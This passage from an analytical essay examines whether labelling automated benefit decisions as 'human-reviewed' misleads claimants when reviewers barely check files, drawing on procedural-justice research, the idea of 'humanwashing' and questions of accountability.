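The first premise is true on average, but less reliably than critics tend to assume. In experiments, the effect of adding a human has ranged from a large gain in perceived fairness to a loss. If a label does not increase acceptance, the argument as stated would not apply, though the label could still mislead people about their chances on appeal.

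The second premise has good support when the label is vague, but weaker support when the label accurately describes what the reviewer does, because people respond to that description. Cigna's batches of denials establish the third premise for at least one organisation, though nobody knows how typical they are.

The fourth premise is harder to judge because it depends on why people wanted a human. Suppose an official carefully reads every file but never notices that the income figures are out of date. The label would mislead a tenant who wanted somebody to catch errors (the control account of procedural justice), but not one who wanted somebody to consider their situation (the relational account). If the official signs without opening the files, the label misleads both tenants.

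MacCoun suggests looking for a mismatch between what people want from a procedure and what it delivers, though he admits that it is surprisingly hard to say what they want. In a study he cites by Tyler, Huo and Lind, people choosing a procedure in advance cared about getting the best outcome, but once they had an outcome, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. A tenant might therefore choose the more accurate review beforehand and later be satisfied with the more courteous one. A council deciding how to handle next year's claims should probably give more weight to what people want beforehand, because a better review can still change those outcomes.

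The fifth premise is a moral claim, so no survey can settle it. It follows from David Beetham's view that people can believe in an authority that their own standards don't justify. Someone who thinks legitimacy consists only of people's belief in an authority would reject the premise, but would then have to say that a council becomes more legitimate by deceiving its tenants more skilfully.

### The double edge of a fair hearing

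Long before AI, scholars worried that authorities could use fair treatment as an easy substitute for fair results. MacCoun reports that a colleague watched lawyers negotiate a settlement with a judge without their clients present. One lawyer warned that the plaintiff might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After telling her story, she agreed to the settlement.

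An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims staff more formal so that fewer customers would contest the results. The executive apparently wanted the meetings to make customers more willing to accept decisions, as a hearing would, whether or not they improved the decisions.

The plaintiff was in a stronger position than most benefit claimants. She could refuse the settlement, and the judge did listen to her, although the terms had already been agreed. A tenant can't veto the council's decision, and the official who signed the letter may not have read anything the tenant wrote.

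*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, named by analogy with greenwashing, means using the language of human involvement to make an AI system look good without disclosing its drawbacks. The paper traces "human in the loop" to remote-controlled machines, where the machine sends information to an operator, who sends instructions back. A benefits decision usually has no such loop. Data goes in and a decision comes out, and the phrase doesn't specify where in that process the human acts or what they can change.

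The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions can encourage this vagueness, because they give an organisation a reason to mention a human without giving details. Wilson, Swana and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing.

That is a useful question, but a missing answer doesn't prove deception, because an organisation may never have tested its reviewers and its managers may sincerely believe that the reviewers catch mistakes. The paper, a short critique, doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. It proposes surveying people who review AI decisions about how often they override the system, which would also provide realistic override rates for experiments on people affected by such decisions.

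A misleading label can harm the reviewer too. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The human can absorb blame that might otherwise reach the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

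The official who signs two hundred letters in a morning is in much the same position. If a newspaper finds that one of those letters wrongly left a family without rent money, that letter will have the official's name on it. The manager who set the target of two hundred letters and the contractor who built the software may not appear in the story.

### Can a signature be worth having anyway?

One defence of the signature is that it gives the tenant somebody to hold responsible. Even an official who corrects no errors can explain the decision, answer questions at a hearing and face discipline for ignoring evidence, none of which software can do in a way that would satisfy most people.

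Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* that including a human in the loop isn't enough to guarantee accountability, although they accept that people commonly expect it to. They distinguish the politicians and managers who choose an algorithm and its goals from the staff who make the final decision in each case. In an employment service, for example, managers might want an algorithm to reduce unemployment among a disadvantaged group, while a caseworker decides which job seekers get training.

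The caseworker can have real power in this arrangement. Using a standard dataset, the researchers found that reviewers could substantially change the overall results even if they could alter only a limited number of recommendations. This gives some support to the accountability defence, since someone who can change the results can reasonably answer for them. But it also means the caseworker needs to know the managers' goals to avoid unknowingly working against them.

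A signature therefore supports accountability if it belongs to someone who had the power to prevent the mistake. A housing official can answer for ignoring a payslip, but only a manager can answer for buying software that uses last year's income. A letter could name both and list what each is responsible for. Ji adds that research on human oversight usually concentrates on whether the professional using the AI exercises sound judgement, when it should also examine whether the person affected can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Naming an official doesn't help a tenant much if the tenant can't reach that official.

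Another defence is that acceptance is valuable in itself. Public money is limited, and some people will always lose. MacCoun notes that procedural justice scholars have long argued that fair treatment helps people with conflicting interests to cooperate. If the council rightly stopped a benefit, a tenant who accepts the decision avoids months of fruitless appeals, and officials have more time for other claims. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, a nearly empty form of control even left people better off, because it got them to use a better forecast.

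Nominal review can be compared to a placebo, which can help a patient who believes in it. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of people considered a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain that it would help, while about 21% considered placebos never acceptable. But the patient in that example benefits from the deception, whereas when a nominal review persuades a tenant to accept a decision, much of the benefit goes to the council, which handles fewer complaints.

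Tenants benefit from accepting a decision only if it was right. If the software gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, greater acceptance may spare some of those 900 tenants a pointless dispute. It may also persuade some of the other 100 to give up money they are owed, because a signature can reassure tenants whether or not the decision is right. The council can't tell whether the benefit outweighs the harm unless it knows how many of its decisions are wrong, and it won't learn that from reviewers who don't open the files.
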